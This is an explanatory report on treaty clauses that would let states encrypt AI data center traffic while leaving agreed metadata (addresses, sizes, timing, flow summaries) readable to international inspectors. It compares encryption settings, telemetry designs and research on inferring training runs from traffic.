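# Treaty clauses that keep traffic metadata readable in encrypted AI data centers

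## What is a metadata transparency clause, and why would states want one?

A metadata transparency clause is a treaty provision that lets a state keep the content of its AI data centers' traffic encrypted, as long as an agreed list of facts about that traffic stays readable to inspectors. Metadata is the information about a message other than its content, such as which machines sent and received it, its size and when it was sent. The content, or payload, might be a user's prompt or part of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model).

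The host is the state whose facility is under inspection, together with the companies that run the facility under its law. The inspector is another state or an international body. Technical papers call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier. The choice of inspector depends a good deal on how many states join the treaty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors in nearly half of cases. The clause covers only declared data centers, which are those the host has listed under the agreement and opened to agreed monitoring.

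### One message between two servers

Suppose server A sends 40 megabytes of data to server B in the same building. A's network interface card (NIC), which connects it to the network, cuts the data into 10,000 packets of 4,000 bytes each. Each packet has a header in front of its payload. The header is a few dozen bytes of addressing and control information, including A's address, B's address, the packet's length and a sequence number that lets B put the pieces back in order. Switches, the boxes where the cables meet, use B's address to choose the next cable. The whole transfer takes 0.8 milliseconds on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second.

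Those 10,000 packets form a flow, a stream of packets between two endpoints. A flow summary describes it in one line: A to B, starting at 14:03:07, lasting 0.8 milliseconds, 10,000 packets, 40 megabytes.

If the payload is encrypted, anyone who copies the packets off the cable gets scrambled bytes. But switches can't deliver packets without an address, so some of the header normally stays readable. The flow summary doesn't depend on the content, so an observer without the key can still learn that A sent B 40 megabytes at 14:03 and did so again every eight seconds for a month.

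### What moves around an AI data center

A large AI data center holds thousands of servers, commonly with eight accelerators each (the chips, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic). Engineers use "north-south" for traffic that enters or leaves the building, such as prompts, answers and training data, and "east-west" for traffic between machines inside it. Accelerators in the same server or rack often exchange data over dedicated short links that bypass the network interface cards (NICs), so a record made at the NICs misses that data. Monitors placed further from the chips capture even less, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that capturing all communication between chips would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, some of it packaged together with the chips.

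Training produces heavy east-west traffic because developers usually train many copies of a model at once and have to keep them in sync. Each copy works through a different batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of proposed adjustments with one entry per weight. The copies have to average their gradients before they take the next step, or they would become different models. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per entry, the gradient is 140 gigabytes. Under ring all-reduce, a common averaging method, each copy sends almost twice that amount at every step. If one copy occupies 64 accelerators, each accelerator sends about 4.4 gigabytes per step, and the steps continue for weeks.

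Serving users produces a different traffic pattern from training. A prompt and its answer are mostly text, and a long exchange may run to some tens of kilobytes. Copies of the model that answer different users work independently, so they exchange very little data. Machines that share a single large copy do send each other a lot of data, but that traffic stays within the group. So if a host has declared that a building only serves users, and groups of its servers start exchanging hundreds of gigabytes in sync, the host should have to explain why. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving users, because in this kind of training the model spends much of its time generating text.

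### Why hosts encrypt

Operators encrypt data center traffic partly to protect model weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Weights cross the network in bulk during training and loading, which makes an unencrypted cable an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. Hospitals, banks and ministries also send prompts that the operator has promised, or is legally bound, to keep private. And cloud companies rent neighboring racks to competing firms, each of which wants protection from the others and sometimes from the cloud company itself.

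A treaty makes this worse, because the inspector may work for the state the host fears most. Baker and colleagues point out that, without strong precautions, a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They also consider the location and ownership of chips much less sensitive than what the chips are computing, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Computations are more sensitive because a rival could immediately use stolen weights or algorithms. Traffic metadata falls somewhere in between, which is part of why states could argue over it for a long time.

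### What an inspector wants to establish

Agreements on AI might cap training, require safety tests before a model's release, or halt work on a dangerous system. Baker and colleagues argue that checking such rules always comes down to the same four tasks:

1. confirm that the declared workloads really ran as the host described them;
2. confirm that those workloads obey the rules, for instance that a model passed a required test;
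3. confirm that the declared data centers ran nothing large besides the declared workloads;
4. confirm that no large data centers or scattered collections of chips exist outside the declaration.

A metadata clause mainly helps inspectors detect undeclared work inside declared buildings. If the host declares that 8,000 accelerators are serving users but their traffic follows the pattern of a training run, the inspector has grounds to ask why. Metadata is less useful for confirming a declared workload, because a pattern that fits training doesn't identify the model or the data. It also can't show whether a model passed a safety test or reveal a building that nobody declared.

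That last gap is serious because a state that wants to cheat will pick the route where it is least likely to get caught. The blog essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China move their AI chips into licensed data centers that each side may audit. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A clause about traffic could do nothing about the other 1.5%.

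The clause doesn't have to catch everything, because Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. Five thousand chips running for 90 days is 10.8 million chip-hours, which is hard to hide in a data center where someone is measuring the traffic. A few dozen chips running for a weekend would be easy to hide. Baker and colleagues mostly accept that, though they concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

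### Three designs

The most direct design is cleartext headers. The host encrypts every payload but leaves agreed header fields readable, and a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, records them for the inspector. The inspector therefore doesn't have to trust anyone's summary of the traffic. But a full 400-gigabit link with 4,000-byte packets carries 12.5 million headers a second, or around 800 megabytes a second at 64 bytes each, so with thousands of links the inspector has to sample. Packet-by-packet records also reveal the most about how the host builds and runs its models, and a dishonest host could use the header fields as a covert channel by hiding information in them.

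At the other extreme, the treaty lists a few fixed telemetry fields, such as bytes sent per minute by each NIC, and the host reports only those. If each of 10,000 NICs reports ten eight-byte counters every minute, the entire facility produces 800 kilobytes of data a minute. Such a short list is easy to negotiate, and the host's security staff can easily check it line by line. But per-minute totals may obscure the traffic rhythm that distinguishes training from other work, and the counters are only as trustworthy as the devices that keep them.

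Signed flow summaries fall between the two. Each NIC or switch writes one record per flow and signs it with a cryptographic key stored in the device, so the inspector can detect later changes. The 10,000 packets in the example become a single entry of perhaps a hundred bytes, and the inspector still knows which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. The signature shows only that a particular key signed the record, not that the device measured the traffic correctly. To check that, the inspector needs attestation (a signed statement by the device about its identity and the software it runs) and probably physical checks as well.

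### Between full access and none

Full access to content is at one end of the range. An inspector who could read everything might compare the traffic with what the declared workload should have produced, and so catch false declarations as well as missing ones. Baker and colleagues have this kind of access in mind when they list network taps among their six layers of verification. They say taps on the links between AI chips are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the host shares the key. To make that tolerable, they would send the captured data to a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides secure, which would take in a great deal of information and output little more than a verdict. They count the tap analysis and the clusters among the problems that still need work.

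At the other end of the range, the inspector sees no traffic at all and has to rely on power meters, staff interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programs could start soon because they need no new technology. Power metering is imprecise. Baker and colleagues report that an AI chip may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its capacity depending on the job, and that no simple method turns a power reading into a count of operations.

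A metadata clause may still be useful despite their conclusion that encryption makes taps useless, because they want more from a tap than the clause promises. Checking that a cluster ran only a claimed workload requires the content of its traffic. Detecting that thousands of machines are synchronizing when they shouldn't be may require much less. The value of a clause depends on whether metadata is enough to detect this when the host is actively trying to disguise its traffic, which is still an open question.

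### Where matters stand in December 2026

No treaty in force appears to contain such a clause. The nearest precedents are old missile treaties that restricted the encryption of flight-test data. Some published proposals come close. Baker and colleagues propose network taps but assume the content is readable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that would monitor AI continuously and send people on site when something looks wrong. Its data sources would include "voluntary telemetry", along with power-grid data, chip export data and patterns in the use of cloud services. They don't specify the telemetry fields, and voluntary reporting is much weaker than a condition attached to the right to encrypt. The *Introducing Plan A* essay puts suitable monitoring technology one to two years away. It also describes data centers with outside connections so slow that stealing a model's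 weights over the network would take decades. Inspectors could check a limit like that by counting the bytes that enter and leave the data center, which is perhaps the easiest metadata rule to imagine. Some other designs would give the inspector only hash commitments, short fingerprints that fix what the data was without revealing it.

Diplomacy is much further behind. The United States and China agreed in May to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi set up the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese government's version contains the same two commitments (ChinaTechNews, *U.S.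 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, which includes both versions). It wasn't clear at the time which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that will work in practice. Checking this agreement would be an odd first use for traffic monitoring, since packet sizes can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

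None of these reported outcomes provides for inspecting a data center, so there is no inspection agreement yet to which a clause about traffic could be added. A confidential draft could exist, but there is no public evidence of one. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the issues left over from Shenzhen are mainly about tariffs.

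## Which parts of encrypted traffic could stay readable?

How much of an encrypted packet stays readable depends on the type of encryption the host uses and, in some cases, on a setting for where in the packet encryption begins. A treaty could prescribe that setting, often before the host has turned encryption on. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026), most leading AI computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks, although NVIDIA is moving its products toward encryption throughout.

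### Cleartext headers: one packet, three kinds of encryption

AI servers mostly exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's NIC writes directly into another machine's memory. In the 40-megabyte transfer described earlier, server A sends 10,000 packets to server B. On an Ethernet network, a typical packet starts with a 14-byte Ethernet header, which gets it across the next cable. A 20-byte IP header follows, with the network addresses of A and B and the packet's length. Then an 8-byte UDP header has a port number that marks the packet as RDMA. The 12-byte RDMA header contains the type of operation, the number of the connection on B and a sequence number. The 4,000 bytes of data follow these 54 bytes of headers.

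The first packet of the transfer also has a 16-byte header containing the location in B's memory where the data should go, an access key for that memory and the length of the whole transfer. An inspector who could read this header would learn from that one packet that the transfer was 40 megabytes long. But the access key works much like a password, so the host has a good reason to keep the header encrypted.

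| Part of the packet | MACsec, no offset | MACsec, offset 30 | IPsec, transport mode | PSP, offset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet addresses | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| IP header (addresses of A and B, length) | Hidden | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| UDP header (ports) | Hidden | Readable | Hidden | Readable |
| RDMA header (operation, connection, sequence number) | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Readable |
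| Data | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

MACsec protects one cable at a time. The device at one end encrypts everything after the Ethernet addresses, and the device at the other end decrypts it. In draft text for the standard, Seaman points out that an observer can still see those addresses, along with the size and timing of each frame. Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues (2026) explain in *MACsec Enhanced* that routers replace the addresses at every hop. On a cable between two switches, the addresses therefore identify only those two switches, which the inspector could also identify by following the cable.

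Operators can expose more of the traffic by setting a confidentiality offset. The MACsec standard from IEEE (2018), the engineering association responsible for Ethernet, defines this as a number of leading bytes that the sender leaves unencrypted but still includes in the integrity check. If someone alters those bytes in transit, the receiver will detect the change, but the check doesn't stop the host from writing something false there before sending.

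The available offsets are 0, 30 and 50 bytes. Nokia's *MACsec capability and encryption offset* recommends 30 for version 4 of the internet protocol (IPv4) and 50 for IPv6. For RDMA, 30 bytes exactly covers the packet type (two bytes), the IPv4 header (20) and the UDP header (eight), and an IPv6 header is 20 bytes longer. For TCP, the protocol behind most ordinary connections, offset 30 leaves only the first eight bytes of a header of at least 20 bytes readable, although Extreme Networks' *Configure the Confidentiality Offset on a Port* says it leaves the TCP header readable.

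A drafter has to match the offset to the IP version. On an IPv4 network, an offset of 50 would leave the RDMA header readable and, in most packets, eight bytes of data after it, enough for four two-byte weights. Loading a 140-gigabyte model would then expose 280 megabytes of its weights. Extreme Networks also warns that one of its switch series drops packets shorter than 67 bytes at offset 50, and an RDMA acknowledgment over IPv4 is about 66 bytes.

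On fast links the offset may not be available. MACsec numbers its packets and can't safely reuse a number under the same key. The original versions use 32-bit numbers, which run out after 4.3 billion packets, or in under six minutes on a full 400-gigabit link with 4,000-byte packets. IEEE's *802.1AEbw-2013* (2013) therefore added versions with 64-bit numbers for links of 100 gigabits and more, but these don't support the offset. Operators of the equipment listed on Juniper's *MACSec* feature page must use 64-bit numbers on every interface at 40 gigabits or above.

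A clause that required only "offset 30" could therefore be impossible for a modern AI cluster's switches to meet. The host could run an original version and change keys every five minutes, if its equipment allows that. Bidgoli and colleagues, who work for Nokia, Broadcom and several telecom companies, propose instead leaving the whole IP header unencrypted, so that routers could forward a packet without decrypting it. Their list of suitable algorithms includes the ones with 64-bit numbers. They report that most of the changes have already been verified in existing networks. But the header would also fall outside the integrity check, so any device on the route could alter it without B noticing.

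IPsec protects a packet from sender to receiver. In transport mode the IP header stays readable. According to Protocol++'s *jipsec Class Reference*, a software manual that summarizes the format, the next two fields are a four-byte number that identifies the set of keys in use and a four-byte sequence number. The sender encrypts the rest, including the UDP and RDMA headers. In tunnel mode it also encrypts the original IP header and adds a new one, which may contain only the addresses of two gateways. A clause that permits IPsec would have to require transport mode, or at least outer addresses that identify individual servers. The usual IPsec format has no offset, so it can't leave inner headers readable as PSP can. IETF's *EESP* (2025), a draft from the internet's main standards body, is meant to meet several needs that the format doesn't, including this one.

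PSP is Google's protocol for encrypting traffic in large data centers. According to Google Cloud, its Crypt Offset setting can leave part of the original transport header authenticated but unencrypted. In Google's *psp-open-source project*, the offset counts in units of four bytes, and several test cases start the encryption right after the port numbers. *psp_security*, an independent implementation, has a six-bit field for the offset, which allows up to 63 units, or 252 bytes.

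For RDMA, the useful offset would be five units, or 20 bytes, which covers the UDP and RDMA headers and no data. The maximum offset would also expose 232 bytes of data in each packet, nearly 6% of its contents, so the clause should give an exact value and not a minimum. PSP's header is readable, so an inspector can check the offset in every packet. MACsec frames have no offset field, so the inspector would have to check whether the bytes after the MACsec tag make sense as an IP header.

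PSP doesn't yet work for every cluster. Linux supports it only for TCP connections and only on NICs with PSP built in, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*. Support for RDMA would have to come from the NIC maker. Many AI clusters use InfiniBand instead of Ethernet, and InfiniBand has its own headers, so drafters would need a separate annex for it.

MACsec and IPsec also number their packets in the clear. This helps a treaty drafter because an inspector can work out the most packets a sender could have sent without recording all the traffic. IEEE notes that a device can work out its packet counts from these numbers, and a network tap could do the same. If an inspector sees packet 1,000,000 and, a second later, packet 13,500,000 under the same key, the sender has used 12.5 million numbers in between. The sender may have skipped some numbers but can't safely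 repeat any, so it sent at most 12.5 million packets in that second.

Padding can also hide metadata. With the method in IEEE's *802.1AEdk*, a sender can pack several frames and some filler into one larger frame, which hides their addresses and sizes. IPsec has optional padding for the same purpose. Either would make traffic records show filler instead of the real traffic, so a clause would have to forbid or limit padding.

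Even with the right settings, an inspector can't keep every header from inside a cluster. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every optical link between groups of 256 accelerators to divert a little of the light, and using an optical switch to connect randomly chosen links to a recorder. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, the recorder would handle about 20 of a group's 205,000 gigabits per second. His full scheme stores hashes of the payloads, and he estimates that storing the headers too would roughly triple the inspector's storage.

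Traffic with the outside world is much lighter than traffic inside the data center. Cankaya calculates that 256 accelerators serving a language model send out less than one gigabit a second, most of it the formatting around each fragment of text. He estimates that taps at the building's edge would cost less than 0.01% of what the data center costs, while sampling the optical links between accelerators would cost 0.2% to 1.5%. Complete header records therefore look realistic for traffic entering or leaving the data center, but traffic inside it would need sampling.

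### Fixed telemetry fields

A telemetry clause avoids most of these questions about protocols, because the host reports only totals. A record for one link might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Link identifier | Server A, NIC 3, to switch 12 |
| Interval | 14:03:00 to 14:04:00 |
| Bytes sent | 35.2 billion |
| Packets sent | 8.8 million |
| Peak rate | 400 gigabits per second, measured over 10 milliseconds |

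In the example, an accelerator in the 70-billion-weight training run from the previous section sends 4.4 gigabytes every eight seconds. Eight bursts fall within this minute, so the average rate is only 4.7 gigabits a second, a little over 1% of the link's capacity. A slow backup that ran all minute could produce the same number of bytes and packets. The peak rate distinguishes the two because each burst fills the link for 88 milliseconds, while the backup never exceeds 4.7 gigabits a second. Storage traffic is also uneven. Cankaya cites figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's file system, which peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second and averages about three.

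A peak rate means little unless the clause also fixes the window for measuring it. Measured over a full second, the same burst would give a peak of 35 gigabits per second instead of 400, so a host that wanted to report a low peak would argue for a long window.

The reporting interval matters even more. Per-minute totals for this link would alternate between seven and eight bursts, hiding the eight-second rhythm. To detect a repeating pattern, an inspector needs at least two measurements per cycle, so here the interval would have to be under four seconds. Shorter intervals produce more data, but the amount is manageable. At 48 bytes per record, 10,000 NICs would produce about 0.7 gigabytes a day with one-minute intervals, 41 gigabytes with one-second intervals and 4 terabytes with 10-millisecond intervals. The host would more likely object on grounds of secrecy, since finer timing also reveals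 more to a rival about how the training works.

Network equipment already counts most of this. IEEE's MACsec standard includes running totals of encrypted packets and bytes. The Linux kernel documentation lists counters for PSP devices that cover packets, bytes, errors and key changes. Software can read a total at the start and end of each interval and subtract. Neither list includes a peak rate, so the host would have to read the counters every few milliseconds, or the manufacturer would have to add the measurement.

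The parties would also have to agree on which bytes to count. MACsec's counters for encrypted data leave out the tag and check value, which add as many as 32 bytes to each packet, but a tap on the cable would include them. With 4,000-byte packets, the two measurements would differ by up to 0.8% even if everyone were honest. IEEE also warns that such statistics can help an attacker and advises operators to encrypt them in transit over the network, so the inspector's telemetry would need to be encrypted too.

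### Labels on each transfer

Cankaya proposes that the host attach a short label to each transfer, because byte counts don't show what the transfer was for. The label would give the job, the type of tensor (the block of numbers the machines are exchanging, such as a gradient), the layer of the model, the position in the text and the training step. A label for A's transfer might read "job 118, gradient, layer 40, step 20,512", with the text position left blank. A 32-byte label would add less than a millionth to the size of a 40-megabyte transfer.

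Cankaya wants the labels so that inspectors can eventually check the content. A secure cluster would repeat a small part of the declared computation and compare the result with a captured tensor. Without a label, the cluster would have to search an enormous number of intermediate results for the match.

Under a clause limited to metadata, nobody would make that comparison, so inspectors would have only the host's word that a label was accurate. They could still look for contradictions, such as a step number that goes backward or a supposed gradient that is much too small for the declared model, but a careful host could avoid both. Labels therefore provide the least evidence of any field discussed here, despite adding the most detail, unless the treaty also allows checks on samples of the content.

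If the host places the label with the data, encryption hides it. Putting the label in the readable part of the packet requires a larger offset, which also exposes the same number of bytes in every later packet, where those bytes contain data instead of a label. A separate log with one line per transfer would be simpler, and the software that coordinates the accelerators already has most of the information.

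### Flow summaries

A switch builds flow summaries by keeping a table. When a packet arrives, the switch reads its source and destination addresses, ports and protocol, and looks for a matching row. If there is a match, the switch adds one to that row's packet count and the packet's length to its byte count. Otherwise it starts a new row. When a flow has had no packets for a set time, or has lasted longer than a set maximum, the switch exports the row and deletes it. IPFIX, the IETF's standard for these exports, gives every field a number and has each device send a template of the fields it uses, so an inspector's software can read records from different manufacturers' devices.

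Timeouts are easy to overlook, but one that is too long could ruin the records. Switches commonly treat a flow as finished after fifteen seconds of silence. A's bursts to B come every eight seconds, so the switch would merge many bursts into one long record that looks like steady traffic. With a one-second threshold, each burst gets its own record.

The encryption protocol also affects which devices can write a useful summary. Under MACsec, every switch decrypts each packet before forwarding it, so it can read all the headers at any offset. IPsec and PSP keep the packet encrypted through the switches, so the switches can read only what a tap could. With PSP at offset 5, they can still read the RDMA connection number. Under IPsec, or with PSP set to hide the RDMA header, only the NICs at either end can summarize traffic by connection.

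With packet mirroring, switches copy packets to a separate server, which assembles similar flow records. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, in use on a commercial training platform since October 2024. Its switches copy the relevant parts of packets, and the flow records contain the start time, source, destination, switches on the route, size and duration. The platform's operators are in much the same position as an inspector, because they rent machines to customers who don't disclose how they have set up their training. The operators used the records to reconstruct when each training step ended.

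Jiang and colleagues mention lost packets, repeated packets and incomplete collection in their data. Mirroring on a MACsec network creates a further risk because the switch copies packets after decrypting them. Bidgoli and colleagues list this among their security concerns. For a treaty, the switch would have to cut each copy to an agreed length, such as the 54 bytes of headers in the RDMA example, and the host would want to verify that it did.

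Sampling cuts the work further. With sFlow, a widely used method, the switch picks packets at random, say one in 10,000, and sends the first part of each, usually 128 bytes, to a collector along with the packet's full length. The collector adds up these lengths and multiplies by 10,000 to estimate the total traffic. This works well for large flows. One accelerator's 4.4-gigabyte burst is 1.1 million packets, so the collector would get about 110 samples and could estimate the burst's size to within about 19% at 95% confidence. Over a day of such bursts, the error falls below 0.2%.

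Sampling works badly for small flows. A's 40-megabyte transfer is 10,000 packets, so the collector gets one sample on average and has a 37% chance of getting none. Full counting would record the transfer every time. Sampling is probably enough if the treaty concerns only training runs that last for months, but the switches or NICs have to count every packet if a single unexpected transfer between two supposedly separate groups of machines would violate it.

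Random sampling of packets, as in sFlow, also differs from the random sampling of links that Cankaya proposes for taps. A tap that opens one link for a few seconds records every packet on it, including the exact spacing of a burst, but misses everything on the other links. sFlow covers all the links but samples only a small fraction of their packets, so it loses the spacing.

### A readable signal on the internet: the QUIC spin bit

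QUIC, an encrypted internet protocol that the IETF standardized in 2021, already leaves a signal readable on purpose. It carries a large part of web traffic and encrypts nearly everything that network operators used to read in TCP headers, including the sequence numbers and acknowledgments they used to measure delay. To let operators still measure delay, QUIC's designers added one unencrypted bit, the spin bit. The client flips it and the server copies the new value back, so it changes once per round trip. An operator can measure the delay by timing these changes, without learning anything else about the connection.

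The spin bit is optional, and hosts that use it must turn it off at random on at least one in 16 connections or network paths, so that people who disable it for privacy don't stand out. *Does It Spin?* (Kunze, Sander and Wehrle, 2023) surveyed more than 200 million web domains and found that about 10% of those that supported QUIC used the bit. Most of the largest cloud companies didn't. Where it was used, the bit gave an accurate delay for only about 30% of connections and greatly overstated it for roughly half. One reason is that the bit changes only when there is a packet to send, so a pause by the server looks like a slow network.

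A web company loses nothing if voluntary telemetry such as the spin bit is missing or wrong, because QUIC works just as well without it. But a packet with the wrong destination IP address doesn't arrive. Treaty drafters should therefore prefer fields that the network needs, although a host that also runs the switches could still assign addresses in misleading ways. If drafters need an extra field, such as a transfer label, they'll have to attach a penalty for leaving it out.

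The spin bit came out of a long argument in the IETF. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF declared in 2014 that pervasive monitoring is an attack and that protocol designers should work against it. Network operators objected that encrypted headers would make it harder to find faults, manage congestion and stop attacks. Fairhurst and Perkins describe the dispute in a 2021 IETF document on the confidentiality of transport headers. Besides privacy, supporters of encryption cited what engineers call ossification, in which equipment along the route starts to depend on a readable field and nobody can then change the protocol without breaking something.

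A treaty could ossify protocols by law, making them hard to change. If it fixed "the first 30 bytes after the MACsec tag" as readable, a host that moved to a new transport protocol might fall out of compliance without hiding anything. In 2019 the IETF advised designing signals for the network deliberately and keeping them separate from the protocol's working parts. That advice favors a treaty that lists the facts to keep readable, such as source, destination, size and time, and puts their byte positions in an annex that technical staff can update.

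The table compares the designs on a full 400-gigabit link. The figures for headers and packet samples are based on 4,000-byte packets, and those for flow summaries are based on 40-megabyte transfers.

| Design | Detail | Data per link | Hardware change | Dependence on the host's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleartext headers | Every packet's size and time, plus the fields before the encryption starts | About 800 megabytes a second | Taps, and encryption equipment that supports a suitable offset | Low for size, timing and delivery addresses; higher for other fields |
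| Fixed telemetry fields | Totals and a peak for each interval | 48 bytes per interval | Little; counters exist, but peak rate may need new firmware | High, unless the inspector can trust or check the counters |
| Transfer labels, added to either of the above | Purpose of each transfer | About 40 kilobytes a second | None, but new software | Almost total without access to content |
| Flow summaries, full counting | Endpoints, start, duration and size of every flow | About 125 kilobytes a second | Little for switches that support IPFIX; signing needs keys in the device | High, unless the inspector can trust the device |
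| Flow estimates, 1 packet in 10,000 | Good totals for large flows; small ones may be missing | About 160 kilobytes a second | Little for switches that support sFlow | High, and the random selection must also be genuine |

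## What can inspectors learn from the metadata alone?

If the host isn't hiding anything, flow records can show how many accelerators are training a model together, how they have divided the work and when each training step ends. The best evidence is LLMPrism, a system that Jiang and colleagues run on a commercial training platform. It needs only flow records and a map of which accelerators are in which server. It doesn't need the payloads, so it should also work on encrypted traffic as long as the addresses stay readable.

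### Reconstructing a training run

Developers divide training between accelerators in several ways, and each produces different traffic. In data parallelism, the method described earlier, copies of the model average their gradients at every step. In pipeline parallelism, one copy's layers are spread over several servers, and each server passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations between accelerators. It needs so much communication that developers usually keep it inside a server, so its traffic doesn't reach the network switches. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of congestion in shared clusters, reports that data-parallel traffic on the network was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times as large for a GPT model.

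LLMPrism first works out which accelerators belong to the same job. It starts with each accelerator in its own group and merges two groups whenever a flow connects them. Suppose a job uses 16 servers with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator exchanges data only with those in the same position in the other servers. The flow records then produce eight groups of 16. All eight groups cover the same 16 servers, so LLMPrism combines them into one job of 128 accelerators. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 jobs from one minute of records, and Jiang and colleagues checked the result with the people running the jobs.

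LLMPrism next distinguishes data-parallel pairs of accelerators from pipeline pairs. The gaps between flows are much shorter within a training step than between steps, so a statistical test for sudden changes can find where each step begins and ends. LLMPrism then counts the distinct flow sizes in each step, because a pipeline pair keeps sending blocks of the same size, while a data-parallel pair usually splits its much larger exchange into flows of several sizes.

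Lost packets and incomplete records can make a data-parallel pair look like a pipeline pair. LLMPrism corrects for this by placing GPUs A and C in the same averaging group if A averages gradients with B and B does so with C. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on five 1,024-GPU jobs with known settings. With one minute of records, it classified 96% of pairs correctly before the correction and 100% after it.

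Finally, LLMPrism builds a timeline for each GPU. It treats the end of each burst of data-parallel traffic as the end of a training step. For a job on 1,024 GPUs, the timeline matched the training software's logs to within 0.3%. On an eight-second step, that would be an error of about 24 milliseconds.

These impressive results come from a platform whose operator was looking for slow network equipment and whose customers had no reason to deceive it. In one case, LLMPrism found switches averaging 30 to 60 gigabits a second when 100 to 180 was normal. The tests covered only training jobs, so they don't show whether LLMPrism can tell training from serving. A host could also easily confuse the grouping step on purpose. A single stray flow between two jobs would merge them, so the host could make many small jobs look like one large one and give the inspector many false leads.

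Coarser records wouldn't support this kind of analysis. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a Japanese AI cluster, found that byte totals from switches couldn't be attributed to individual jobs. During one measurement, another job on six servers inflated the totals. The cluster's 60-second readings also smoothed out the bursts within each training step.

Monitoring only the building's outside connections would miss the gradients that machines inside exchange during training. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, downloads of training data and uploads of saved models may give a weak signal on those connections, but a host can remove it by disconnecting the training network from the outside. A clause meant to detect hidden training therefore has to cover east-west traffic, which travels between machines inside the data center.

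### Counting bytes

A much simpler way to look for training is to measure how much data moves between groups of accelerators. For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype from two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They trained two small language models across both servers and measured about 2 to 3 gigabytes a second on the link. When they served a text model instead, the average was about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. Video generation needed less, because each clip took so long to compute.

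One alarm was set at 1 megabyte a second and another at 2 gigabytes in an hour. The training runs exceeded the first limit more than a thousandfold, while ordinary serving stayed below it once the model had loaded.

To see whether the gap would persist at a larger scale, they made a rough estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights:

- **Training:** At two bytes per weight, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. Each group of accelerators has to send and receive that amount at every step. With a 10-second step, that is 134 gigabytes a second in each direction.
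- **Serving:** A fast GPU might process 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 GPUs needs 1.44 megabytes a second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin round these to 100 gigabytes and 1 megabyte a second, a difference of 100,000 times. An earlier calculation by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found an even larger gap for Llama 3.1 405B. Training it on groups of 128 H100 GPUs would take 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, and serving it would take 85 kilobytes. (The two estimates aren't fully independent, since Scher supervised the prototype project.)

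By the DeepSeek estimate, a busy group of 72 GPUs would send 1.44 megabytes a second just by serving text. That would set off the prototype's alarm, so the threshold has to increase with the size of the group. The right threshold also depends on how the host packages the text. Cankaya's upper estimate of a gigabit a second for 256 accelerators, most of it formatting, equals up to 35 megabytes a second for 72.

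Loading a model also breaks the limit, because a 140-gigabyte model would take 39 hours to load at 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts or sending the model through a server that the inspector trusts. If the treaty allowed bursts for loading, it would have to restrict them to one direction so that the host couldn't use them to exchange gradients.

The paper acknowledges other limits of the prototype. It used only four GPUs on ordinary Ethernet, which is very different from a modern cluster. The monitor sampled only every 15 seconds, so a host could time short bursts to avoid the rate alarm until the hourly total caught them. The monitor also ran on the host's own machines, where the host could falsify the readings.

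### Serving can be heavy too

The prototype ran its text model on a single server, so the model's internal traffic never had to cross the link. Large services often use more than one server. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes llm-d, an open-source serving platform that can use separate machines for processing prompts and for generating answers. It can also split a single model across many servers.

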